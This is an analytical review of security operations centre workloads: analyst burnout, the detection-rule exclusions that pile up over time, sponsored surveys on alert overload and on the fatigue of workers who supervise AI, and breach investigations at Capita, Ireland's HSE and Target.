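The project eventually covered five SOCs over four years. In *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017), the researchers write that they found boredom where they had expected urgent teamwork and creative problem-solving. Their first fieldworker was frustrated and burned out within a few weeks. He traced malware infections by matching entries in separate logs, which took about ten minutes per event. He handled at least 15 events a day, which took two to three hours.

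The analyst handled fifteen events a day, far fewer than in most accounts of alert fatigue. The work still wore him out because it demanded intense concentration and left no room for thought. A security operations center that halved its alerts but kept the work just as mechanical might therefore see little improvement in morale.

*A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, by Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, builds a theory of burnout from six months of fieldwork at one corporate SOC. The theory links an analyst's skills, the authority that managers grant, the freedom to handle cases creatively, and professional growth. Managers give little access to analysts they consider unskilled. Without access, analysts can only follow the written procedure and escalate whatever it doesn't cover. They learn nothing new, so their skills stay low and managers see no reason to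 trust them with more. Analysts burn out as the work becomes repetitive and seems to achieve nothing.

Performance measures can start this cycle or make it worse. A SOC has to justify its budget, and the number of closed tickets is easy to report. Analysts whose managers count tickets have good reason to close the easy ones quickly and pass on the hard ones, which are the ones they would learn from. One of the first three SOCs counted tickets per analyst per day and the time spent on each, although some incidents take far longer than others.

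The same researchers checked the theory against field notes from a university SOC and found that it fit there too. This is modest support, since people with a theory in mind can usually find examples of it in a large set of notes. The fieldworkers were also students with technical training, who may find routine work duller than other new analysts do. But they worked in the job for months and saw things a visitor would miss, and their account explains why people burn out in SOCs where the queue is manageable. Field notes can't settle whether burned-out analysts miss more attacks.

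### Moving facts between systems

The burned-out fieldworker spent his time reconciling information across tools. This work can involve many systems. According to the field notes from the large corporate SOC, its analysts used seven, not counting websites. They had two linked SIEM consoles, one for the main queue and one for raw events and device history. They also had three ticketing systems, for incidents, detection rule changes and requests to the networking team, as well as a wiki for the official shift log and a shared email inbox.

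Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe an investigation that began with an alert that a computer had downloaded a malicious file from one of the company's servers. The analyst worked out from the alert that the server was running a website, opened the site in a browser and found a single odd link. The analyst then downloaded the file, uploaded it to several malware-scanning sites and reported the result to a manager. Because groups of neighbouring machines had been compromised together before, the analyst returned to the SIEM to search their logs and found more suspicious traffic. Finally, someone opened a case for the incident team.

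At each step, a person transferred an address, a file or a conclusion from one system to the next. When an alert led to a case or a request for a rule change, the analyst added the case or ticket number to the alert's notes. Analysts also entered new cases and requests in the shift log on the wiki.

The best measurement of the time lost to this comes from the task that took ten minutes per event. Sundaramurthy and colleagues built a simple tool that gathered the logs in one database, matched them automatically and gave the analyst a completed ticket. They report that it cut the time per event from ten minutes to ten seconds. For 15 events a day, that reduces the work from two and a half hours to two and a half minutes. The figure covers one task at one SOC and comes from the people who built the tool, but it fits what Banstola and colleagues saw years later at another university SOC, where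 judgment took only a small fraction of the analysts' time.

Time is easier to measure than the mistakes people make while switching. Bhasker lists three likely mistakes: copying a value wrongly, forgetting the context halfway through, and misreading a term that means different things in two systems. All are plausible, but the article has no data, and these field studies did not count such errors either. A SOC could count some copying errors by comparing the addresses in its tickets with those in the original alerts.

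Yang and colleagues measured a loss of information that happens before an analyst is involved. To keep the number of alerts down, the research centre's monitor combined repeated scans from one source into a single alert and dropped the list of machines scanned. As a result, only 52% of the second period's alerts identified the target. To recover the missing targets, the researchers had to match the alerts with a much larger log of network connections, which the centre deletes after two years. Anyone who later needed to know which machines an attacker had tried would have to do the same matching.

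Software can do the copying, but comparing independent sources is a part of this work worth keeping, because it is often how an analyst finds out that an alert is wrong. Interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues that they seldom trust a single source and feel more confident when several tools agree.

### How exclusions accumulate

Analysts who repeatedly see the same harmless alert can also keep it from appearing. At the large corporate SOC, a pilot could hide alerts about one machine for a few hours, a co-pilot could hide them for longer, and a senior analyst could approve a permanent entry. Anyone who wanted the rule itself changed could send a request to the engineers.

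The usual change to a rule is an exclusion, a clause that stops it from alerting in a given circumstance. Suppose a rule alerts when someone deletes the scheduled tasks that keep a computer protected, as an intruder might. An antivirus program also deletes and recreates those tasks whenever it upgrades itself, so each upgrade sets off an alert on every machine. An analyst investigates several of these alerts, finds the same cause each time and asks for a fix.

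The person who maintains the rule has few good options. They can't remove the antivirus program, and deleting the rule would let intruders do the same thing undetected. Lowering the alert's severity would not reduce the number of alerts. Making the rule more precise takes time, and may be impossible if the log contains nothing that distinguishes an upgrade from an attack. So the maintainer adds a clause such as "unless the account belongs to a machine". The upgrade alerts stop the same day, and the rule still detects a person who deletes the tasks using their own account, but it no longer detects an intruder who has taken over a machine account.

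Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined how exclusions in detection rules change over time. Companies rarely publish their rules, so they used SigmaHQ, a public collection that many organisations draw on. They compared successive versions of 2,355 rules across 8,234 revisions over about nine years. They counted a revision as adding an exclusion if it added a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert and added no new coverage.

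By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 had a net increase and 37 a net decrease. Exclusions also accounted for a growing share of revisions, from 3.3% in the first half of the period to 7.9% in the second.

Dhananjeyan and U used survival analysis to estimate how long exclusions last, which let them include recent exclusions that had not yet ended. They estimate that 86.7% remain in force after three years. When maintainers withdrew an exclusion, they did so within six months about half the time, and almost never after two years.

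The researchers describe 86.7% as a lower bound, but this does not seem right. They count an exclusion as withdrawn only when the rule's total number of exclusions falls back to what it was before the addition. If a maintainer adds one exclusion, then a second, and later withdraws the first, the total stays above the starting point, so the withdrawal isn't counted. This could happen fairly often, because rules that gain one exclusion often gain more. Still, withdrawals were so rare overall that a large majority of exclusions would probably survive under any reasonable way of counting.

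Other errors are smaller. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and could judge 58 of the detected additions. Of these, 48 were genuine, which would put the true number of additions nearer 1,360. Some of the recorded withdrawals were only spelling changes, so the real ratio is more lopsided than the recorded one.

Removing an exclusion is nobody's task. An analyst who is tired of an alert has every reason to ask for an exclusion, and the maintainer can see at once that it worked. To remove it, someone would have to find out why it was added, whether the software that caused the alerts is still in use, and whether the alerts would return. People usually review a rule because it has fired, and the exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. Whoever removes it also risks blame if the alerts return, while the benefit is detecting an attack that might never come.

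One rule in the collection flags programs that load a component used to manage backup copies of files. Ransomware loads it just before encrypting a disk, but backup software also loads it every day. The rule gained 27 exclusions, and 24 are still in force. A maintainer replaced the other three with slightly different versions. In October 2022 the rule gained an exclusion for everything in the standard folder for installed programs. According to a comment beside it, each organisation should replace the folder with the specific programs it uses. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

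An old exclusion is still valid if the antivirus program still behaves the same way, and Dhananjeyan and U acknowledge that they can't tell from rule text alone which exclusions are mistakes. They also looked for signs that maintainers take more care where more is at stake. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only cover for a type of attack as on rules for attacks that other rules also covered (p = 0.49). But the first group had only 71 exclusions, of which maintainers had withdrawn eight, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

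Unlike a SOC's engineers, SigmaHQ's maintainers receive complaints from many organisations and don't work through the alerts the rules generate. A SOC knows its own network, so it could prune its exclusions more often, or it could be too busy to prune them at all. Organisations that copy the public rules inherit SigmaHQ's exclusions, including ones for software they have never installed.

Some SOCs try to avoid the problem by not releasing noisy rules. The large corporate SOC tested new alert sources in a separate queue and moved them to the main one only when analysts judged that people could act on the results. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) identifies design choices that create needless work, such as writing rules that don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules written broadly to catch more attacks also take up more of analysts' time. Applying better design principles at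 one SOC reduced the workload while maintaining coverage.

Dhananjeyan and U suggest reviewing existing exclusions in an order based on how much each one hides and how easily an intruder could qualify for it. They classified 5,336 file names and locations that appear in exclusions. A program without special privileges could imitate about 64% of them just by using the right name. Most of those cover a single file, but 657 are broad, and the researchers would start with those 657. They would leave alone another 984 that are narrow and require an intruder to have already gained high privileges.

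## Surveys of analysts and of workers who supervise AI

Field researchers have worked inside only a few security operations centres, while surveys have covered hundreds of organisations and produced many of the commonly quoted figures on alert overload. Estimates range from about 100 to more than 4,000 alerts a day, and estimates of the share that nobody investigates range from about a quarter to nearly two thirds.

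### The main estimates

The SANS Institute has surveyed SOC staff every year for a decade. Its two latest reports are *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) and *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026). According to Dropzone AI's *Download the 2025 SANS SOC Survey Report* (2025), the 2025 survey included 457 security teams. Both reports cover staffing, tools and metrics, but neither gives the number of alerts per day or the share left uninvestigated.

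Those figures come from companies that sell security software. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed practitioners for Crogl, which announced the results in *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026). Vectra AI ran its own survey and gives the alert figures in *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* (2026). Kohgadai, a marketing director at Prophet Security, summarises the company's survey in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026).

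| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | Alerts per day | Left uninvestigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS 2025 ‒ Crowley | 457 teams in 57 countries | Elastic | Not reported | Not reported |
| SANS 2026 ‒ Crowley | 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 leaders | Horizon3.ai | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ponemon 2026 ‒ Crogl | 649 practitioners in North America | Crogl | 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra 2026 ‒ Vectra AI | 1,450 practitioners and leaders worldwide | Vectra AI | 2,992 | 63% "unaddressed" |
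| Prophet 2026 ‒ Kohgadai | 250 practitioners and leaders | Prophet Security | Mean near 1,000, median about 100 | Mean 28%, median 22% |

The sponsored paper in which SANS Institute calculated a need for 94 analysts cites the 2025 SOC Survey as finding that two thirds of teams can't keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Neither figure is in the published survey report. They may come from unpublished answers or a different survey, but without a source they are a poor basis for a budget request.

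### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in firm size. In Prophet's survey, a few very large organisations pull the mean up to about ten times the median, so a typical respondent receives far fewer alerts than the mean. Crogl and Vectra also report averages, which may describe a few huge companies better than an ordinary one. In Prophet's previous survey, which Kohgadai (2025) summarised in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, firms with at least 20,000 employees received 3,181 alerts a day, while the average across all firms was 960. A survey that recruited mostly large firms could therefore match Vectra's figure even if its SOCs were no busier than others of their size.

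The result also depends on how a survey averages the shares. Suppose one firm receives 100 alerts and leaves 10% uninvestigated, while another receives 10,000 and leaves 60%. The average of the two firms' shares is 35%, but about 60% of all the alerts go uninvestigated. Prophet reports the share for the average organisation. The phrase "63% of alerts" could mean either the average firm's share or the share of all alerts.

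Respondents may also count different things as alerts. At the supercomputing centre whose logs researchers analysed, automatic blocking handled nearly half of the alerts before they reached people, so a manager there could honestly have reported either all alerts or only those left after blocking.

It is unclear what "investigated" means in the Ponemon survey. According to TechSpective, the average organisation surveyed had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day. To investigate 37% of them, each person would have to handle about 229 in an eight-hour day, spending roughly two minutes on each. Respondents to Prophet's survey said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that pace, seven people could complete about 45 a day, or 1% of the alerts. Either software did much of the investigating in the Ponemon survey, or respondents counted a quick look as an investigation.

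Many respondents were probably also guessing. Only 43% of organisations track their false positive rate, according to the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025). Respondents still had to say how often they encountered false positives, and 62% chose one of the two highest bands, which together cover rates of 41% and above. Someone who handles alerts might estimate this fairly well from memory, but most respondents to many security surveys are managers. Of the 1,540 people in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 29% were executives, 47% were directors, managers or team leads, and 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders.

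Managers and analysts can also disagree about working conditions. In the 2026 SANS survey, 59% of leaders said management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of practitioners. Crowley treats this as two views of the same organisation, but the two groups answered separate surveys and may work for different employers. He also writes that the gap has appeared every year the question was asked, although the leaders' questionnaire was new in 2026. Even with only 69 leaders, the gap is too wide to be chance, but its cause is less certain.

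The form of the question can change how serious alert overload looks. When Lemon's respondents could select multiple challenges, 73% selected false positives. When SANS asked leaders in 2026 for the single biggest barrier to using their SOC fully, 4% chose having too many alerts to look into, and 24% chose a lack of visibility across the enterprise. The two surveys asked different people about slightly different things, but many people can also share a problem that few of them consider their biggest.

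Surveys also differ on whether alert volumes are rising. Vectra's average has fallen by a third since 2023, from 4,484 alerts a day to 2,992, but the same Vectra AI page cites a Cybersecurity Insiders survey in which 77% of organisations reported rising volumes. A change in a survey's average may only reflect a change in who answered, unless the same organisations respond each year.

### The sponsors' interest

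Crogl, Vectra AI and Prophet Security all sell software meant to reduce analysts' workload, so all three gain from evidence that analysts are overwhelmed. A sponsor can influence a survey's findings without inventing data, by choosing which questions to ask and which answer to put in the headline. But sponsorship can't explain all the differences between the surveys. Prophet and Crogl sell similar products, yet the share of alerts left uninvestigated is less than half as large in Prophet's survey as in Crogl's.

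Sponsors that sell AI tools also have an interest in findings that the tools work well. Rapid7, which sells such tools, commissioned a survey of 500 security professionals from the research firm Omdia. *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reported that 98% of them said AI reduces alert fatigue. Rapid7 also sponsored Lemon's survey for SANS, published eight months earlier, in which 16% rated AI tools extremely effective at identifying threats and 13% rated them ineffective. The results don't contradict each other, because AI tools improved between the surveys and a tool can save effort without finding more attacks.

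SANS also has a commercial interest, because it sells security training. In its survey reports, it stresses the shortage of skilled staff and advertises its courses. But it publishes far more about its respondents than the vendors do in their summaries, and it has promised to release the 2026 responses with names removed, which would let others check the analysis.

### Ignored alerts that became incidents

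In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents had seen an ignored alert turn out to matter. Kohgadai defines such an alert as one that "risked" exposing customer data, stopping systems or disrupting the business. Press coverage made the claim stronger. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes incidents that "exposed data, disrupted operations, or created business risk". The survey figure covers both actual exposures and risks of exposure, which are much more common.

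The 60% is a share of respondents, not of alerts. An organisation at Prophet's medians receives 100 alerts a day and leaves 22 uninvestigated, or about 8,000 a year. A respondent there would answer yes whether one of those 8,000 proved important or fifty did. Prophet also reports that 34% saw this happen three or more times in twelve months, but it is unclear whether that is 34% of all respondents or of the 60%. Three cases a year would be about one in 2,700 uninvestigated alerts.

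Some 46% of organisations with over 5,000 employees reported repeated cases, compared with 13% of the smallest. Larger organisations also receive more alerts, so they would report repeated cases more often even if an ignored alert were no more likely to matter there than at a small organisation.

Ignoring these alerts is still risky, since one serious breach can cost more than years of investigations. The true number of ignored alerts that mattered may also be higher, because respondents can report only the cases that someone later traced back to an alert. But Prophet's survey can't show whether analysts chose badly, because that would require comparing the ignored alerts with the ones they opened. If one in 2,700 ignored alerts mattered and one in 50 opened alerts did, the analysts were prioritising well with too little time. An investigation also might not have prevented the harm, because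 the alert may have come too late.

### "Brain fry" among workers who use AI

The best-known survey of people who supervise AI covers ordinary office work. In March 2026, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues published *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, which surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Bedard works for Boston Consulting Group, which ran the study. The researchers define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios reported in *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* that 14% of AI users said they had experienced it.

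The word "ever" covers both someone who had one bad afternoon and someone exhausted every day. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their fatigue, which they may not know. After a long day with an AI tool under a tight deadline, a worker could blame the tool or the deadline.

The study makes two separate comparisons.

| | Workers compared | Differences reported |
|---|---|---|
| By oversight | Those whose AI work needed a lot of oversight, with those whose work needed less | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
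| By brain fry | Those who reported brain fry, with those who did not | 33% more decision fatigue, 39% more major errors, 34% intending to quit instead of 25% |

Press reports tend to label findings about both oversight and brain fry as brain fry, as *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) does with the figures for oversight and for quitting. People with brain fry make 39% more major errors than people without it, but a reader could take this as the effect of supervising AI, even though some people with a lot of oversight work don't have brain fry. Two findings also share the same number, which adds to the confusion, since 14% of AI users have brain fry and workers with more oversight expend 14% more mental effort.

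Comparing workers with and without brain fry is also partly circular, because people who say that AI has worn them out will naturally report more fatigue of other kinds, including decision fatigue. Researchers disagree about whether people who feel decision fatigue make worse decisions. The result on errors is more interesting, but the workers reported their own errors, and someone who feels foggy may notice or remember more mistakes without making more. A 39% increase is also hard to interpret without the starting level, since going from 10 errors a year to 14 is very different from going from one in ten years to slightly more than one.

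The difference in plans to quit is easier to interpret because both percentages are available. At most about 208 of the 1,488 workers could have reported brain fry. With a group that small, the true gap could plausibly be between 2 and 16 percentage points.

### Why one survey can't show the cause

BCG uses causal language about these results. It writes in its summary of the article by Bedard and colleagues that brain fry "can increase" errors, and in the abstract in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* that AI tools "may be causing" exhaustion. Both are possible, but the study is cross-sectional. It surveyed each person once, so it can show which experiences occur together but not which came first.

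The causation could also run the other way, since workers who are already exhausted may find AI output harder to check and describe the same task as needing more oversight. Rogelberg also reports that workers felt more productive with up to three AI tools and much less productive with four or more. Using too many tools could lower productivity, but people who are struggling to get results might also keep trying new ones.

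Something else, such as a hectic job, could cause both heavy oversight and brain fry. Suppose half of 1,000 workers have hectic jobs, in which 20% get brain fry, and half have calm jobs, in which 8% do. Suppose also that oversight doesn't affect anyone's chance of brain fry, but that 60% of the hectic jobs involve a lot of oversight, compared with 20% of the calm ones.

| | Hectic jobs | Calm jobs | With brain fry |
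|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of oversight | 300 | 100 | 68 of 400 (17%) |
| Little oversight | 200 | 400 | 72 of 600 (12%) |

In that case, workers who do a lot of oversight are about 40% more likely to have brain fry, even though the oversight didn't cause it. Researchers can adjust for how hectic each job is if they measured it, but they can't adjust for differences they didn't ask about. Mood is an especially difficult one, because someone who fills in the questionnaire on a bad day may report a heavier workload, more fatigue and more errors.

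A company could test the effect of oversight by randomly assigning some workers to supervise two agents and others four, then checking their output for planted errors. Surveying the same people before and after they start supervising agents would provide weaker evidence, but better than a single survey, because each person's earlier answers would serve as a baseline.

### Supervising AI inside a SOC

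SOC surveys now cover this kind of work too. Torq, which sells SOC automation, reports 8.6 hours a week of AI oversight, about a fifth of a 40-hour week, and says that nine in ten respondents don't consider this a problem. In Prophet's survey, 57% of organisations that use AI require a person to review every verdict before the alert is closed. The AI's verdict can make each decision quicker, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions. Reviewing verdicts also depends on people noticing when the AI is wrong. Only 30% of the AI users in Prophet's survey said the AI's verdicts match those of an experienced analyst at least 90% of the time.

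Much AI use has no formal review process. In the 2026 SANS survey, 79% of respondents used AI tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley warns that analysts may trust output they lack the expertise to challenge. The survey gives some reason for that concern but did not test whether analysts accept wrong answers.

### What to ask people and what to count

Surveys are a good way to learn how people experience their work, and the results here are fairly consistent. In both 2025 and 2026, about a third of practitioners told SANS that management pays close attention to their staffing needs. Complaints about fragmented tools also recur in surveys by different sponsors. In Vectra's survey, 56% of respondents reported losing hours every week to switching between tools, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. In Splunk's *State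 of Security 2025* (2025), 51% named poor integration as a source of inefficiency. Both companies sell security platforms, but the complaint matches what field researchers saw.

The 2026 SANS report states that meaningful work has ranked first for three years running among the reasons people stay in their jobs, whereas the 2025 report ranked career progression first. Both probably matter, but the ranking is too unreliable to guide a retention policy.

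There is little reason to ask people for numbers that software already records. A SOC can count alerts at each stage, from the detector to the analyst's queue, and publish the definition it used. Ticket records can show which alerts someone opened and for how long, though that time may include breaks. Measuring the catch rate requires planted attacks or another test with known answers.

A SOC could also investigate a random sample of the alerts it ignores. At Prophet's median of 45 minutes per investigation, five a week would take less than four hours. But even if all 260 in a year proved harmless, more than 90 of the 8,000 ignored alerts could still be real, at 95% confidence. To find the rare costly case, the SOC would also have to search its logs for ignored alerts that preceded each known incident.

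## Incidents in which warnings were raised and not acted on

Official investigators sometimes do this kind of search after a serious incident. They may have staffing records and the times of each alert and response, so they can compare overload with other explanations. In each of the three cyberattacks below, security software detected the intruder days or weeks before the worst damage. The fourth case, a refinery explosion, involved a flood of alarms in an emergency.

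### Capita: 58 hours to answer one alert

Capita is a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, whose work includes running pension schemes for other organisations. In October 2025 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Capita and its pensions subsidiary a total of £14 million over a cyberattack in March 2023. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) includes a detailed timeline.

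| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Detection software raises a "P2" alert, the second highest of four priorities |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | The SOC receives a further alert about a missed response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a domain administrator account, which has wide powers over the network |
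| 23 March, 13:06 | Software identifies a malicious program, QakBot, collecting passwords on the first computer |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines that computer |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out of the network |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker starts deploying ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays |

The attacker took data on 6,656,037 people. For some of them it included bank details, health information or criminal record checks.

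The alert was easy to understand. It was in plain English, contained the words "Threat Alert – High", identified the computer and came with a written procedure. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour, but took 58 hours and 7 minutes to respond to this one.

Capita often had only one analyst on shift, whereas the ICO considers three typical for an organisation of its size. The alert went unresolved for 58 hours, more than seven eight-hour shifts. If the SOC was staffed around the clock, several analysts worked during that time, so one person's tiredness can't explain the delay. The timeline doesn't record anyone opening the alert before the quarantine, so it is unclear whether analysts saw it and put it aside or never reached it.

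Capita told the ICO that its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than usual. In the first three weeks of March, daily alerts were 22% above the average for the previous six months, and the number of P2 alerts had doubled. The ICO rejected the increase as an explanation because the SOC had responded to fewer than 30% of P2 alerts on time in every month since November. The on-time rate was lower in December and January, when there were fewer alerts, than in March. On the morning of the attack, no P1 alerts were open that could have drawn the analyst away.

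This is a good argument against a sudden overload, but a chronic one is still possible. A SOC that is late for about three quarters of its high-priority alerts, month after month, either has too much work for its staff or organises it poorly. The monthly figures suggest that organisation was at least part of the problem. The SOC had more P2 alerts in March than in January and responded on time to a larger share of them, which it could not have done if analysts had already reached a fixed limit on such alerts. They may have made time by putting off less urgent ones. The published notice redacts the daily alert counts, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the analysts were.

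The regulator also found problems that extra analysts would not have solved. Staff checked the status of incidents by hand, and the SOC could not isolate a computer automatically. Capita later said that its software had stopped the malicious file at once and that the SOC had raised a ticket to take the laptop off the network. If so, the failure was partly in routing, because nobody acted on the ticket for two days. The ICO was sceptical because Capita had not mentioned this in its earlier answers. It also pointed out that the file had run for long enough to download the attacker's tools.

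The ICO also thinks the software should have raised the alert's severity to P1 once it detected QakBot or Cobalt Strike, a tool that attackers use to control machines remotely. But the first dated detection of QakBot in the timeline is on 23 March, a day after the attacker gained administrator access. Raising the severity then would have been too late to prevent that access, though it would have come six days before the data theft began.

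The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have confined the attack to one computer. The attacker first used the administrator account 4 hours and 21 minutes after the alert, which supports that conclusion. The SOC had another chance to limit the harm when it quarantined the computer. The attacker had already moved elsewhere in the network, but the data was still safe for another five days. The written procedure required analysts to find out how far an attack had spread, and the ICO could not establish whether they had looked.

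Capita's managers knew that the security operations centre was struggling. They received a proposal for improvements in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack. By early 2024 the company had more than doubled its number of analysts. The Information Commissioner's Office took this as evidence that Capita could have afforded the extra analysts sooner.

### Ireland's health service: warnings that staff misread

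The Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health services, has 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. On 14 May 2021 ransomware forced it to switch off all its IT systems. Many staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the health service's board, traces the start of the attack to eight weeks before the shutdown. It refers to the hospitals by letter.

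| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 March | An employee opens a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email |
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike and a second tool common in ransomware attacks, but does not block them because it is set only to monitor |
| 7 May | The attacker breaks into the health service's servers |
| 10 May | Hospital C asks its security provider about Cobalt Strike alerts, and the provider tells it the risk is low |
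| 12 May | Hospital A hires outside investigators and asks the health service about two suspicious network addresses |
| 12 May | The health service's own security provider reports alerts on two servers, and staff scan them the same day |
| 13 May | The health service wrongly concludes that the suspicious activity started at Hospital A |
| 13 May | The provider reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asks colleagues to restart servers |
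| 14 May, 01:00 | The attacker runs the ransomware at the health service and six hospitals |

In the last two days, staff responded to warnings quickly but chose the wrong response. A scan or a restart may deal with one infected machine, but it does little against an attacker who already controls powerful accounts. When Hospital A asked about the two addresses, the health service correctly identified them as its own servers but got the direction of the attack backwards, so it mistook evidence of its own infection for evidence of an infection elsewhere.

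PwC attributes much of this to a lack of expertise. The health service had the equivalent of about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff, two of them students, and the team lacked the experience its jobs required. No single senior person was responsible for security. The hospitals shared a network but made many of their own IT decisions, with no common minimum security standard. The first infected computer had not received an antivirus update for over a year.

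Workload may also have contributed. Only five of the 15 worked in security operations. At 40 hours a week each, they could provide 200 hours of cover before holidays or illness, barely enough to keep one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week. This might explain why threats that first appeared on 7 May were still unhandled on 13 May. However, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*, PwC also found that the health service didn't have enough expertise to understand what it was seeing, even though the attacker's actions were "noisy and unstealthy". More staff with the same training might have run more scans without recognising the attack.

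Two other organisations recognised the attack in time. Hospital A reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The ransomware ran at six other hospitals but not there. Ireland's Department of Health received a warning from its security provider on 13 May, called in specialists and installed new detection software on most of its systems. The software blocked the ransomware across nearly all of its network.

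These comparisons are imperfect because the hospitals differed in luck and software. Hospital A's antivirus program had deleted the attacker's software from several machines. Hospital C's program had failed to quarantine it on two machines, but the hospital's provider believed the program had dealt with the threat and so gave the reassuring advice. Hospital C noticed the alerts and asked the right question, so neither alert fatigue nor a long queue explains its failure to investigate.

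### Target: ignored or misjudged?

Attackers entered the network of the American retailer Target on 12 November 2013, using login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By the end of November, they had infected most of Target's checkout terminals with software that copied customers' card details, according to *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff.

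Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of the company's servers around 28 November. On 30 November the attackers installed three versions of a program to move the stolen data out of the network, and they updated it twice over the night of 2 December. A second security product, FireEye, raised an urgent alert at each installation. The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the first FireEye alerts to prevent the theft. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the US Justice Department contacted it.

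The thieves took details of 40 million payment cards and other personal data on up to 70 million customers. The staff report adds these figures to get a maximum of 110 million people. But Target later found that at least 12 million people were in both groups, which would lower the maximum to 98 million.

According to the staff report, Target's security team did not react to the FireEye alerts. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, gave a different account in testimony on the day the report came out. He said that Target's systems had detected some of the intruders' activity and passed it to the security operations center, where staff had evaluated it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). If so, the staff misjudged at least some of the warnings rather than ignoring them, and a rested analyst with plenty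 of time could make the same mistake.

Neither account is strong evidence of what the analysts did. The committee's staff relied on press reports and expert analyses, and their description of the FireEye alerts comes from a single magazine article. Mulligan had access to the company's findings but had an interest in defending its conduct, and he didn't specify which activity the analysts evaluated or why they dismissed it.

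Mulligan said that Target logged more than a billion events a day, which software reduced to a few hundred for the SOC to review. Analysts opened dozens of cases from these. If each event took ten minutes to review, 300 would take 50 hours, or just over six eight-hour shifts. That should be manageable for one of the largest retailers in the United States, but Mulligan did not say how many analysts Target had.

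Two features of the software may have mattered more than the number of alerts. FireEye labelled the threat "malware.binary", a generic name that didn't describe what the program did. FireEye could also have deleted the program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. A company may have good reason to keep that setting off, since deleting files by mistake can stop a business from working, but a person then has to recognise the threat before the program is removed. The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggested that analysts might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. The staff had no figures on how often it did, so alert fatigue is only a guess here.

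### Milford Haven: an alarm flood

Industrial control rooms had too many alarms long before SOCs existed. On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, investigated. One finding in its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, was that too many alarms during the emergency had made the operators' response less effective.

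This is a more direct finding of overload than any from the three cyberattacks, but the mechanism differs from alert fatigue. In a refinery emergency, one fault can set off many alarms within minutes, all of which may be correct. If an alarm sounds every 5 seconds for ten minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to deal with each, the 120 alarms take 40 minutes to work through. Even a fully rested operator who trusts every alarm and takes them in order would reach the last one about half an hour after it sounded.

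The Health and Safety Executive lists several other causes. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the screens did not give operators an overview of the process. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but the valve reading would still have misled them. The process industries have since adopted limits on alarm rates, which address only part of what went wrong at Milford Haven.

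### How hindsight distorts these cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Anyone who reads about the Target breach today knows which alerts mattered, but the analysts saw those alerts among everything else that reached the SOC. At 300 events a day, about 4,500 would have arrived between 28 November and 12 December. If each of the five FireEye installations produced one alert and the antivirus software produced another, the attack accounted for six of those events, or one in 750.

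The alerts may still have been easy to spot, because FireEye marked them as urgent. Missing several in a few days would be hard to excuse if urgent alerts were rare, but much easier to understand if there were fifty a day. A fair judgment of the analysts therefore depends on how many other urgent alerts they received, and neither Senate document gives that number.

Incident reports are also a biased sample. Investigators rarely examine an ignored alert unless it led to serious harm, so the many harmless cases go unreported. At Capita, for example, if the SOC received ten P2 alerts a day, which is only an assumption, and was late for three quarters of them, it would have responded late to about 1,000 between the start of November and the day of the attack. One late response in March led to the theft of millions of people's data. The case is good evidence that a slow response can allow a disaster,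 but it doesn't show how often that happens. The survey responses from people who had seen an ignored alert turn out to matter don't show this either.

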